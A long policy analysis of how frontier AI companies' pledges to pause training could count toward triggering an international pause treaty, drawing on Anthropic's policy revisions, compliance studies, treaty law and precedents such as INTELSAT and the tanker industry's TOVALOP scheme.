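The pledge takes effect when the other companies have signed, not when they have stopped. On a literal reading of Anthropic's June essay, the company would wait until its rivals had verifiably slowed or stopped. If every company used that wording, none would go first. A certificate followed by a common stopping date avoids this problem.

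The definition of the act is the weakest part. Inspectors can measure computing power, but Finke's objection to treaty limits, that models would keep improving below them, applies here too. A ban on all capabilities research would cover those improvements, but inspectors would find it much harder to check. The draft uses the narrower definition because a promise nobody can check would be worth little to the other signatories.

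### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause was once much firmer. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each level would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

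Anthropic's policy at first let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to pause as binding.

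Version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards but, according to Williams and Freund, changed the starting point for future ones. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and reserve the right to go lower if competitors did not match it. Now it starts lower and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

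In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a lengthy laboratory trial had shown that the risk was high. Second, the US government had moved slowly on safety and was prioritising competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND, for instance, describes its top standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

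The collective action problem underlies all three. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Williams and Freund report a further justification. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

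Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought the world would lose a useful warning, because a company's decision to pause would have been a credible sign of danger, while a report that disclosed high risk and justified deployment anyway would not provoke the same reaction. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that Anthropic would largely be evaluating itself. They also report complaints that Anthropic had let the old promise look more binding than it was.

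On closer reading, the two AI governance specialists mostly came to accept the new version. It introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which they thought valuable enough to help make up for the lost promise, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They were also less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. A drafter who counted the published promise in 2025 would have counted one that even sympathetic readers doubted.

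Anthropic's reasons for dropping the old promise do not apply to the model pledge. The company mainly objected to stopping alone, and the model pledge has no effect until its rivals sign. The pledge also depends on whether the listed companies have signed, rather than on a test of what an AI system can do.

After the February change, Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July, making five in under five months. One clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Others revised capability thresholds and reduced the number of employees who must receive unredacted risk reports. The board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, but the company doesn't have to tell anyone outside in advance. A rival that had paused in reliance on the policy could learn of a change only on the day it took effect.

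Anthropic's record on smaller promises is better. It disclosed that a 2024 review of its own compliance found a few lapses, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met one of its published safety goals almost three months early by completing an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The company does not treat these goals as hard commitments. Keeping promises like these is weak evidence that a company would keep one that took it out of the AI race, and Anthropic withdrew its own such promise before it had to act on it.

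The appendix on competitors became relevant in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had activated part of the policy, and that the Future of Life Institute and its head, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. The appendix's requirements now presumably depend on whether Anthropic has a clear lead, or on how good its rivals' safety measures are, and Anthropic judges both.

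On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Most statements come with no such action, but a drafter should not count this one toward a pause in development, because a company can hold back a release and keep training. The pause may not have cost the company much either, since its shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

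### Seoul, the White House and the safety frameworks

Other companies' commitments have a mixed record too. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for keeping severe risks within limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve had done so and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had therefore not published the limits at which it had promised to stop.

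Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The terms quoted in the paper are about testing models and fixing problems, so they could not count toward a pause.

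Publishing a framework was the easier part of the Seoul promise. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave firm language higher marks than phrases such as "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

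One criterion asked whether the company had a clear policy of halting development when it could not put sufficient safeguards in place. No company scored above 50%. Four reached that mark, each with a different weakness:

- OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at critical levels of capability, but did not address withdrawing models already in use.
- Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models, but was vaguer about models it had deployed.
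- Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release it from the promise.
- xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The other eight companies scored 25% or less. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, the last version with the commitment to pause, so the company would probably score lower today.

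These scores measure the wording of promises to stop for safety reasons, rather than because rivals have stopped. They also leave out conduct, which Stelling and colleagues show can differ from what a company has promised. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual published account of its evaluations, despite a commitment in its framework to share such results. The scoring is still useful for an admission test because it shows that companies with time to choose their words mostly phrase a promise to stop so that they keep the decision for themselves.

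The wording can also weaken over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's third version added a provision letting the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes and point out that, without one, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. They credit Anthropic with explaining its larger retreat at length.

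The closest thing to a compliance study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the eight commitments that companies began making in July 2023. It scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the trained parameters needed to copy a model, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may guard their weights well without disclosing it, but the lack of disclosure is still a problem for anyone who has to rely on the promise, and it is the reason for requiring consent to verification. None of the eight commitments was a promise to stop, so even these scores are for promises that were easier to keep.

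### A strict test or a loose one

The obvious objection to the six requirements is that no company statement from 2026 meets all of them, which leaves today's total at zero. Campaigners spent much of the year getting executives to say anything about stopping, and a registrar who rejected every statement might discourage other executives from making one. A company that never wanted a pause could also use the test as an excuse, saying that it had offered a pledge and been refused.

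A loose test has a worse problem, because it could trigger the pause when no company has promised to switch anything off. Suppose the drafter counted any public statement by a company's leader in favour of pausing or slowing down together with others. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI would all qualify without making that promise. Epoch AI estimates that they have about 84% of the computing power of the five leading US developers, so together they would easily meet a 55% threshold.

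The two mistakes also differ in whom they harm. When the test is too strict, everyone can see that the count is zero, and each company can see which terms it would have to add. Companies discover that the test is too loose only after the pause has supposedly begun. This harms the company that took the pause seriously, like A when it stops alone in the three-company game, and makes that company unlikely to sign again.

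So the strict test is the better choice, though the drafter can soften its effect. The registrar could publish a second list of statements that fell short, showing which terms each one lacks. These statements would not count toward the threshold. Anthropic's entry might read "needs an observable condition and a notice period", which would give its board, its staff and outside campaigners something specific to ask for.

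The missing terms have precedents, since companies have already accepted much stronger terms one at a time. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. OpenAI has written "halt further development" into a framework, and G42, an Emirati company, has committed to annual external audits of its compliance. A sceptic could object that G42 is not at the frontier and that SaferAI helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies that face less pressure to carry them out.

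The pause agreement could set the duration, the inspection rules and the notice period, and each company's board could accept them in a short resolution. But only the company can authorize the pledge and agree to stop, and most of the 2026 statements lack both that authority and that agreement.

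## Ways to write company pledges into the activation clause

Once a company has signed a pledge that passes the admission test, the drafter has to decide what effect the pledge will have on a treaty between states. The company cannot simply join the treaty, because the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states.

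A pledge can still affect when the treaty starts. Article 24 lets a treaty enter into force "in such manner and upon such date as it may provide", so the trigger does not have to be ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty's obligations. A treaty could start when ten states ratify, or when a registrar certifies that five companies have promised to stop training. In the second case, the pledges would only trigger the treaty. Each company's duty to stop would still come from its own pledge or from its country's law.

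One precedent is INTELSAT, an organisation that ran a global system of communications satellites. States set it up in 1971 through a treaty for themselves and a separate Operating Agreement for whoever would invest in the satellites. According to the United Nations' text of the treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), each state had to sign the Operating Agreement itself or designate a telecommunications entity, "public or private", to sign it. The treaty could not take effect until the necessary states or their entities had signed the Operating Agreement, so its start could depend on a private company's signature.

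The drafter needs to state the condition in the treaty, because a treaty without an entry clause takes effect only once every state that negotiated it has consented. The trigger should be the registrar's certificate. To count a ratification, an official only has to check that a state has filed a valid document, but somebody has to judge whether a pledge meets the six requirements. Without a certificate, states could disagree about whether the pause had begun. The registrar can start work before the treaty takes effect, because under Article 24 the provisions on entry into force apply as soon as the negotiators adopt the text.

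Article 18 of the convention obliges a state that has ratified a treaty to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose before it takes effect, unless that is unduly delayed. Companies have no such duty, so the pledge should forbid a rush of training before the pause begins. Article 55 keeps a treaty in force even if the number of parties later falls below the number needed to start it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If pledges had supplied a third of the threshold and the companies then withdrew, the states would presumably still have to observe the pause. A pause treaty should therefore provide for a review whenever the total drops below the threshold.

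States could also bring the treaty into force with only a few ratifications, so that they can set up the registrar and the inspectors. The higher threshold would then apply to the article that requires the pause. The sample clauses below concern that threshold.

To compare the designs, suppose companies in country X have 50% of the world's frontier computing power, companies in Y have 30% and companies in Z have 20%. The threshold is 60%. Every company in X has signed a qualifying pledge, but X's government has not ratified the treaty. Y's government has ratified it, but none of Y's companies has signed a pledge. In Z, the government has not ratified the treaty and no company has signed a pledge.

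### Recording pledges without counting them

> The Registrar shall publish every qualifying pledge, but only ratifications by States shall count toward the threshold.

The count in the example is 30%, so nobody stops. The main advantage of this design is that once a pause begins, every government counted has accepted a legal duty to keep it. The drafter also doesn't need to weight companies. The typical failure is that companies can do everything asked of them without changing the result. X's companies would get no more credit for a signed pledge than for a speech, so they would have little reason to negotiate over inspections and notice periods.

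The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, gives private groups a larger role by letting them vote on its conventions. Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The delegates vote individually, and adopting a convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments have half of the votes, so even when they all agree, they need at least a third of the employers' and workers' delegates as well. Once a convention is adopted, only ratifications by states count toward bringing it into force.

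A pause treaty could likewise let companies vote on the text but not count them toward the threshold. The companies might then insist on inspection rules that they could follow. However, an ILO employers' delegate represents a whole country's employers, and it is hard to see who could represent both Anthropic and Meta, whose leaders took opposite positions on a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. A frontier developer would also be voting on whether to stop its own main activity, which ILO employers rarely have to do. The workers' seat may be the more interesting part of the model, because the employees who petitioned Washington for pacing tools would have had their own vote, whatever their employers thought.

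### Adding pledges to the states' total

> The pause begins when ratifying States and companies with qualifying pledges together account for at least 60% of frontier computing power, with none counted twice.

The count is now 80%, so the pause starts without X's government. This design is attractive because a reluctant government cannot delay a pause that its own industry has accepted. While the US government leaves AI companies to regulate themselves, this may be the only clause under which American computing power would soon count toward the threshold.

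The usual problem with counting pledges this way is that the total looks firmer than it is. Country Y's ratification covers all of its companies, present and future, but the pledges in country X cover only the companies that signed them. A new company could start training in X the next day, and X's government could fund it, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. A discount could reduce the weight of unreliable pledges, but it would not bind a company that never signed. Y would accept a legal duty in exchange for weaker promises, and its parliament might refuse to ratify on those terms.

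INTELSAT weighted the votes of governments and companies on a single scale, and its rules show how to limit the largest participants. Votes on its Board of Governors depended on investment shares, which were based on how much each signatory used the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held.

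A pause treaty could borrow the cap and the minimum of four participants. The minimum would prevent OpenAI and Google DeepMind from starting a pause by themselves, no matter how much the estimates of their computing power changed.

INTELSAT had an easier problem in two respects. Either a state or its designated entity signed the Operating Agreement, so each country was counted once, whereas a pause treaty might count both a country and its companies. INTELSAT could also measure how much each signatory used its satellites, while a registrar would have to rely on outside estimates of computing power or on the companies' own figures.

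### Separate thresholds for companies and states

> The pause begins when States with at least 60% of frontier computing power have ratified this treaty and companies with at least 60% have lodged qualifying pledges.

In the example, states account for 30% and companies for 50%, so neither threshold is met. The advantage of requiring both is that when the pause began, companies would already have admitted inspectors and agreed on what they must stop, and governments would have the legal power to act against a company that broke its pledge.

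The typical failure is a double veto. Suppose X now ratifies. States account for 80%, but companies are still at 50% because none of Y's has signed. Y's government could order its companies to stop, but the clause would still delay the pause until some of them volunteered. A higher threshold makes the problem worse. If signatories had to account for 75% of the five US developers' combined computing power, OpenAI or Google DeepMind could block the pause alone. A company in that position could ask for subsidies or lighter regulation in return for signing.

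The INTELSAT treaty combined several tests in this way. It needed two-thirds of the states in an earlier interim arrangement, and those states or their entities had to hold two-thirds of the investment quotas and have signed the Operating Agreement. The treaty also had to take effect within 18 months of opening for signature on 20 August 1971, and it did so on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline. The United Nations text lists at least fifteen states that completed the formalities in December 1972. Perhaps they hurried to meet the deadline, though some acted after the treaty had already met its tests.

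A pause treaty could avoid the double veto by adapting INTELSAT's rules for amendments. An INTELSAT amendment needed approval from either two-thirds of the member states, if they or their entities held two-thirds of the investment shares, or 85% of the states, whatever their shares. The treaty could drop the company threshold once states with 85% of frontier computing power had ratified, since those states could compel the companies that refused to sign.

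But INTELSAT offered its members satellite service and a return on their capital, so they had a reason to finish before the deadline. A company that signs a pause pledge gains only its rivals' restraint. If it doubts that this is worth giving up training for, it may be happy to see the deadline pass.

Companies can make ratification more attractive by taking on some of its costs. Tanker owners did this for the Supplementary Fund Protocol, a treaty that created a fund to compensate victims of oil spills and exposed companies that receive oil to a possible extra burden. West P&I, a marine insurer, describes a binding contract called TOPIA, in which tanker owners agree to repay the fund half of what it pays out for tanker spills, partly to encourage as many states as possible to ratify. AI companies could offer to pay for the inspectors that a ratifying state would have to admit.

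The tanker owners also timed their related contract, STOPIA, to take effect simultaneously with the protocol, according to West P&I. If a company's pledge starts on the day the states' pause starts, neither side has to stop first. As with the model pledge, the treaty must then count signatures rather than pledges already in effect.

### A company pause that lapses unless states follow

> Signatory companies shall stop training when companies with at least half of frontier computing power have signed. They may resume after 12 months unless States with at least 60% of frontier computing power have ratified the treaty by then.

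This clause belongs in a contract among the companies, since a treaty between states cannot bind them directly. In the example, X's companies stop immediately. But Y and Z have only 50% between them, so the pause cannot continue past the year unless X's government ratifies.

The advantage is speed, and the best evidence for it comes from the tanker industry. In March 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled its whole cargo, polluting English and French coasts. Seven oil companies then proposed that tanker owners voluntarily accept responsibility for spills. The resulting Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP) dates from January 1969, according to *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by ITOPF, which administered the scheme. TOVALOP became fully effective that October, when owners of half the world's tanker tonnage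 had joined, and reached 80% six months later. By 1977 it covered 98% of the "Free World" tanker fleet, according to the conference paper *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977).

In 1969, governments adopted a treaty on the same subject, the Civil Liability Convention. It required eight countries to join, including five with at least a million tons of tankers each. It did not enter into force until June 1975 (Wood, 1975, *Toward Compatible International and Domestic Regimes of Civil Liability for Oil Pollution*). The governments took more than five years to meet their threshold, compared with about nine months for the companies.

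Clothing companies did much worse with a lower threshold. In March 2012 PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed a memorandum with unions and labour rights groups to make garment factories in Bangladesh safer. PVH committed up to $1 million to the programme, which would start when at least three other "well-known" brands or retailers signed, according to SGB Online's *PVH Corp to Spend 1MM to Improve Factory Safety in Bangladesh*.

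*The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, which both signed the memorandum, recounts what followed. The German retailer Tchibo signed in September, bringing the total to two of the four companies needed. Gap had contributed to the text but announced its own programme in October. In November a factory fire killed more than 100 workers, but no third company signed. Walmart, Tesco and two other retailers instead suggested a vaguer plan. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed, killing over 1,100 people. Unions and campaigners issued a revised agreement less than two weeks later. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, accepted it on 13 May, and almost forty companies followed within days.

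The size of the threshold does not explain the difference, since the tanker owners needed half of a worldwide industry and the clothing companies needed only four signatures. Cost probably explains more. According to Wood, TOVALOP covered only clean-up and limited an owner's liability to the lesser of $100 per ton of the ship or $10 million per incident. Insurers agreed to cover these claims, and some ports required certificates from ITOPF, which gave owners another reason to join. The Bangladesh memorandum committed brands to public reports on their suppliers' factories and to prices that would cover repairs. Companies that disliked those terms could support the vaguer plan.

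A pause is more like the Bangladesh memorandum. Its costs begin on the first day, no insurer would cover them, and a company that wanted an easier commitment could point to its own safety framework or the White House accord. The Bangladesh case also suggests that a disaster can get companies to sign faster than better drafting can, but a pause on AI development is supposed to begin before the disaster.

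An AI company could usefully copy PVH's promise to make good-faith efforts toward the memorandum's aims even if no other brands joined. The company could promise to admit the registrar's inspectors immediately and to stop training only when the others had signed. The registrar could then test the inspections before anyone relied on them.

Even if enough companies sign, this design typically fails because the deadline passes before the treaty enters into force. The INTELSAT treaty took almost 18 months to do so. The Paris Agreement took less than a year, but few treaties take effect that quickly. A government that wants its companies to resume only has to wait for the deadline, and companies that regret stopping can lobby against ratification.

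The drafter cannot safely allow much more time, either. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That is longer than China's present lag, because much of its progress comes from American models and methods, but a 12-month pause by American companies alone would still be about long enough for China to catch up. The proposals favour slowing down in the United States first, extending the slowdown internationally if possible, and speeding up again if China is about to take the lead.

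AI Futures Project also warns that an international agreement could leave a large stock of computing power unused, which could cause very rapid progress if the agreement dissolved. The same could happen when a company pause lapsed and every signatory resumed training on the same day with a year's worth of new chips. A contract could reduce this risk by letting companies return to full training in stages.

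TOVALOP had no such deadline. Its founders meant it to last until treaties replaced it, and by 1977 the Civil Liability Convention had done so in 32 countries. Elsewhere ratification was slow, so the owners redrafted their agreement in 1978 to match the treaty's main provisions. They kept it for 27 years and let it lapse in February 1997, when it no longer seemed necessary or cost-effective, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997).

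Under the TOVALOP model, a company pause would continue until states took over, however long that took, and few boards would agree to that. The signatories could instead vote every six months on whether to continue. If the pause continued by default unless a majority voted to end it, one nervous company could not end it by abstaining.

### Counting only the pledges that host governments endorse

> A company's qualifying pledge shall count toward the threshold once the government of the country where the company is headquartered has endorsed the pledge in writing.

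In the example, the count stays at 30% until X's government endorses the pledges and then rises to 80%. The main advantage is that ministers may be able to endorse a pledge faster than a legislature could ratify a treaty, and the endorsement still puts the government on record as supporting the pause. President Trump's signature on the White House accord gives some reason to think a government might endorse such pledges.

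When a requirement for government endorsement fails, it is usually because the government regains the veto that counting companies was meant to avoid. A government could also endorse a pledge and then undermine it. The treaty should therefore define an endorsement as a promise not to order or pay the company, or a replacement, to resume the work, and to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing the endorsement. The location of a company's headquarters may also be the wrong way to decide which government must endorse its pledge. British endorsement of a pledge by Google DeepMind would achieve little if the company's American parent could move the work to California. For a subsidiary, the treaty should also require endorsement from the parent company's government.

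INTELSAT's rules on withdrawal are a good model for tying a company to its government. A designated company could not leave by itself. Its government had to send the notice, which meant accepting the decision, and then had to take the company's place, designate another entity or leave INTELSAT as well. Under a similar rule, if OpenAI wanted to abandon its pledge, the US government would have to either order the company to stay paused or withdraw its own endorsement. The other participants would then know whether the US government had accepted OpenAI's decision.

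The comparison is weaker for countries with several developers. INTELSAT needed only one signatory from each country, but the United States has at least five frontier developers, and endorsing all five pledges would leave a sixth company free to train. INTELSAT had trouble with outsiders too. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* describes how five corporations applied to run their own intercontinental satellite services, which pressured the United States to reconsider its aims in the system. The treaty required consultation before anyone in a member country set up a rival international system, but member states could respond only with recommendations.

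The treaty also exempted separate satellites used solely for national security. A pause with the same exemption would let a government train frontier models for its armed forces while its companies could not. An endorsement should therefore also cover the government's own projects.

### Slow governments and unwilling ones

The best clause depends on why the host government has not ratified. If X's government supports the pause but its legislature is slow, the drafter can combine several designs. X's companies stop under their own contract, X's government endorses their pledges within a few weeks, and the count reaches 80%, so Y must stop too. When X ratifies, its share replaces its companies' pledges in the count.

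If X's government opposes the pause, it will not endorse the pledges, and a company pause will expire after a year. Recording the pledges or setting separate thresholds produces no pause. Only adding the pledges to the states' total can start a pause that also binds Y. Y would then have to decide whether a halt by X's current companies is enough reason to stop, given that X's government could pay someone else to continue.

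## Weighting a company against its host government

A clause that counts company pledges together with state commitments must give each participant a weight. A state and its companies often commit the same chips to the pause, and a company may be more likely than a state to break its pledge. The registrar therefore needs one rule to avoid counting the same chips twice and another to discount the remaining pledges for the risk that they will be broken.

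### The overlap rule

Once a government has ratified the pause treaty, it must stop every developer under its jurisdiction, so a pledge from one of them does not increase the number of chips covered by the pause on training. The pledge may still help, since inspectors will have an easier time with a willing company.

A country therefore contributes its full share of frontier computing power if its government is bound. Otherwise it contributes the shares of its pledging companies, each multiplied by a discount, which is a factor between 0 and 1 that allows for the chance that the company breaks its pledge. As a formula:

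- if the government is bound, *W* = *S*
- if the government is not bound, *W* = *d*₁*s*₁ + *d*₂*s*₂ + …

Here *W* is the country's contribution and *S* is its developers' combined share. Each *s* is one pledging company's share, and each *d* is that company's discount. The pause starts when all countries' contributions add up to the threshold. No country can contribute more than its *S*, so the total cannot exceed 100%.

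In a hypothetical example, developers in country U have 70% of frontier computing power, those in V have 15% and those in the rest of the world have 15%. The threshold for a pause is 80%. Three of U's companies have pledged to stop: A with 25%, B with 20% and C with 15%. U's other developers, which together have 10%, have not.

If U's government ratifies, the companies' pledges no longer count under the rule, and U contributes the state's 70 points. A registrar who also added the companies' 60 would get 130 from a country that has only 70.

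Now suppose that U's government has not ratified, but V has, along with other countries worth 10 points. The states supply 25 points. At full weight the three companies add 60, and the pause starts with a total of 85. At a discount factor of one half they add 30, and the total of 55 is below the threshold of 80. The companies have to supply 55 of their 60 points, so the pause starts only if the discount factor is about 0.92 or higher. Even a registrar who trusted the companies enough to choose 0.9 would get a total of 79, one point too few.

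### Why the discount is not the chance of success

Suppose the registrar thinks each company has a 70% chance of keeping its pledge, and so sets every discount at 0.7. The three companies then contribute 42 points, which is the average amount of computing power that would stay switched off if the same situation arose many times.

In the example, the pause holds only if all three companies keep their pledges, because coverage falls from 85 to 70 if even C, the smallest, resumes training. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all three keep their pledges is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, not 70%. Even at 0.92, the lowest discount that starts the pause, the chance is only about 77%.

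The companies probably wouldn't decide independently. One order from U's government could make all three resume, and if A broke its pledge, B and C would have less reason to keep theirs. In the extreme case, where they always act alike, there is a 70% chance that all three keep their pledges and a 30% chance that all three break them. The average is still 42 points, so the discounted total is the same whether the chance of success is 70% or the 34% it would be if the companies decided independently.

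The treaty could address this separately by setting a lower threshold for continuing the pause than for starting it. If 60 points were enough to continue, the pause in the example would survive the loss of any one company, even A. If the companies decide independently, the chance that at most one of them resumes training is about 78%. But the remaining participants may not be willing to keep pausing while A trains.

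There is also little evidence on how large the discount should be. Thousands of companies have made climate pledges, but *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress* notes that few studies have examined whether such initiatives delivered what they promised. No frontier developer has been through a coordinated pause. The treaty should therefore state the discount as a negotiated figure, so that the registrar doesn't have to announce how much it trusts each company.

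### How climate researchers remove overlap

The Paris Agreement counted only states, but researchers have since estimated how much the pledges of companies, cities and regions add to national policy. In *Global climate action from cities, regions, and businesses*, Kuramochi, Smit and colleagues (2021) projected each country's emissions under its current policies, then credited a pledge only with reductions beyond that projection. They left out all 68 energy utilities with targets in the European Union and Britain because the EU's emissions trading system already covered them. The overlap rule treats a company the same way once its government has ratified.

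Companies' pledges to cut emissions can also overlap with cities' pledges, since a company with a target may have a factory in a city that has one too. The method used by Kuramochi and colleagues estimates this overlap from averages. If cities with targets accounted for 40% of an industry's emissions, and companies in that industry had promised to cut 10 million tonnes, the method would treat 4 million of those tonnes as falling inside the cities and subtract them from the total. This works only if the pledging companies are spread evenly across the country.

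Another approach is to record which pledging parties fall under the jurisdiction of others. *ClimActor, harmonized transnational data on climate network participation* describes a database that lists the levels of government above each city, so that an analyst can check whether New York City's pledge adds anything to New York State's. The registrar of a pause can easily do the same for companies, because there are few frontier developers and each one's host government is known.

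The climate results also show that how much companies, cities and regions can add depends partly on government policy. In the United States, Kuramochi and colleagues found that 559 of them could together cut 2030 emissions to 15–18% below the level expected from national policy. More than 3,800 in the EU and Britain could achieve only 3–5%. One reason is that European policy was already expected to cut emissions by about a quarter between 2018 and 2030, compared with about 3% for American policy. Leaving out the utilities also lowered the European figure.

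These estimates assume that everyone keeps their pledges in full, a discount of 1. *Fusing subnational with national climate action is central to decarbonization* (Hultman, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter method. It covers American states, cities and businesses while the federal government was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, so it is the closest climate parallel to a company pause without Washington. Its estimates remove overlap within each sector, and its main scenario excludes promises to cut emissions that had no binding mechanism. For example, the scenario includes the renewable energy mandates of 28 states but not the non-binding goals of 142 cities.

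On this basis, emissions would fall to 25% below their 2005 level by 2030. More ambitious action by the same kinds of participant would increase the reduction to 37%, and adding federal action would increase it to 49%. A registrar could likewise publish the total at several discounts. In the hypothetical example, weights of zero, one half and one would give totals of 25, 55 and 85 points. Researchers can present a range of scenarios, but negotiators would still have to pick one discount to determine whether the treaty starts.

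Climate researchers have had less success accounting for overlap within supply chains, where a steelmaker and a carmaker may both promise to cut the same tonne of emissions. *Global Climate Action 2023* (Roelfsema, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the extent of this overlap is uncertain because it is hard to estimate. AI also has a supply chain, since some developers train their models on other companies' chips.

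### Who carries the weight of rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. If a registrar counted Google by the chips it owns and Anthropic by the chips it uses, the chips that Google rents to Anthropic would count twice.

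Epoch AI counts rented chips toward the developer that uses them, not toward the owner's own laboratory. The treaty should do the same, because the user decides whether to train a frontier model. The table below applies this rule to the five leading US developers at the end of 2025. The shares come from Epoch AI's median estimates. Each range shows how a company's share would vary across Epoch AI's 90% interval for that company, with the other four held at their medians.

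| Developer | Share of the five-company total | Range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 22–33% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 18–36% | Google |
| Anthropic | 19% | 15–26% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | 11–24% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 9–11% | SpaceX |

Some of these figures rest on evidence too weak for a treaty. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity its rival had. The figures also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The registrar would need meter readings from the data centres, and the treaty should fix the date for measuring the shares. Otherwise a company could push the total over the threshold, or back below it, just by installing more chips.

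The five-company total also leaves out Chinese developers, and adding them would reduce every share in the table. Counting all AI chips would reduce the shares much further, because most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* explains. The five developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million, so all five could sign and still supply less than half of the total. The threshold for a pause on frontier training should be a share of frontier developers' computing power.

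Weighting companies by the computing power they own would be even worse. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the total that Epoch AI tracks, so they would have most of the weight, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost none.

Developers also use their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. A pause on training would leave the half that serves users running. It still makes sense to count all of a company's computing power, because the company can switch chips from serving users to training, and total capacity is harder to disguise than how it is used.

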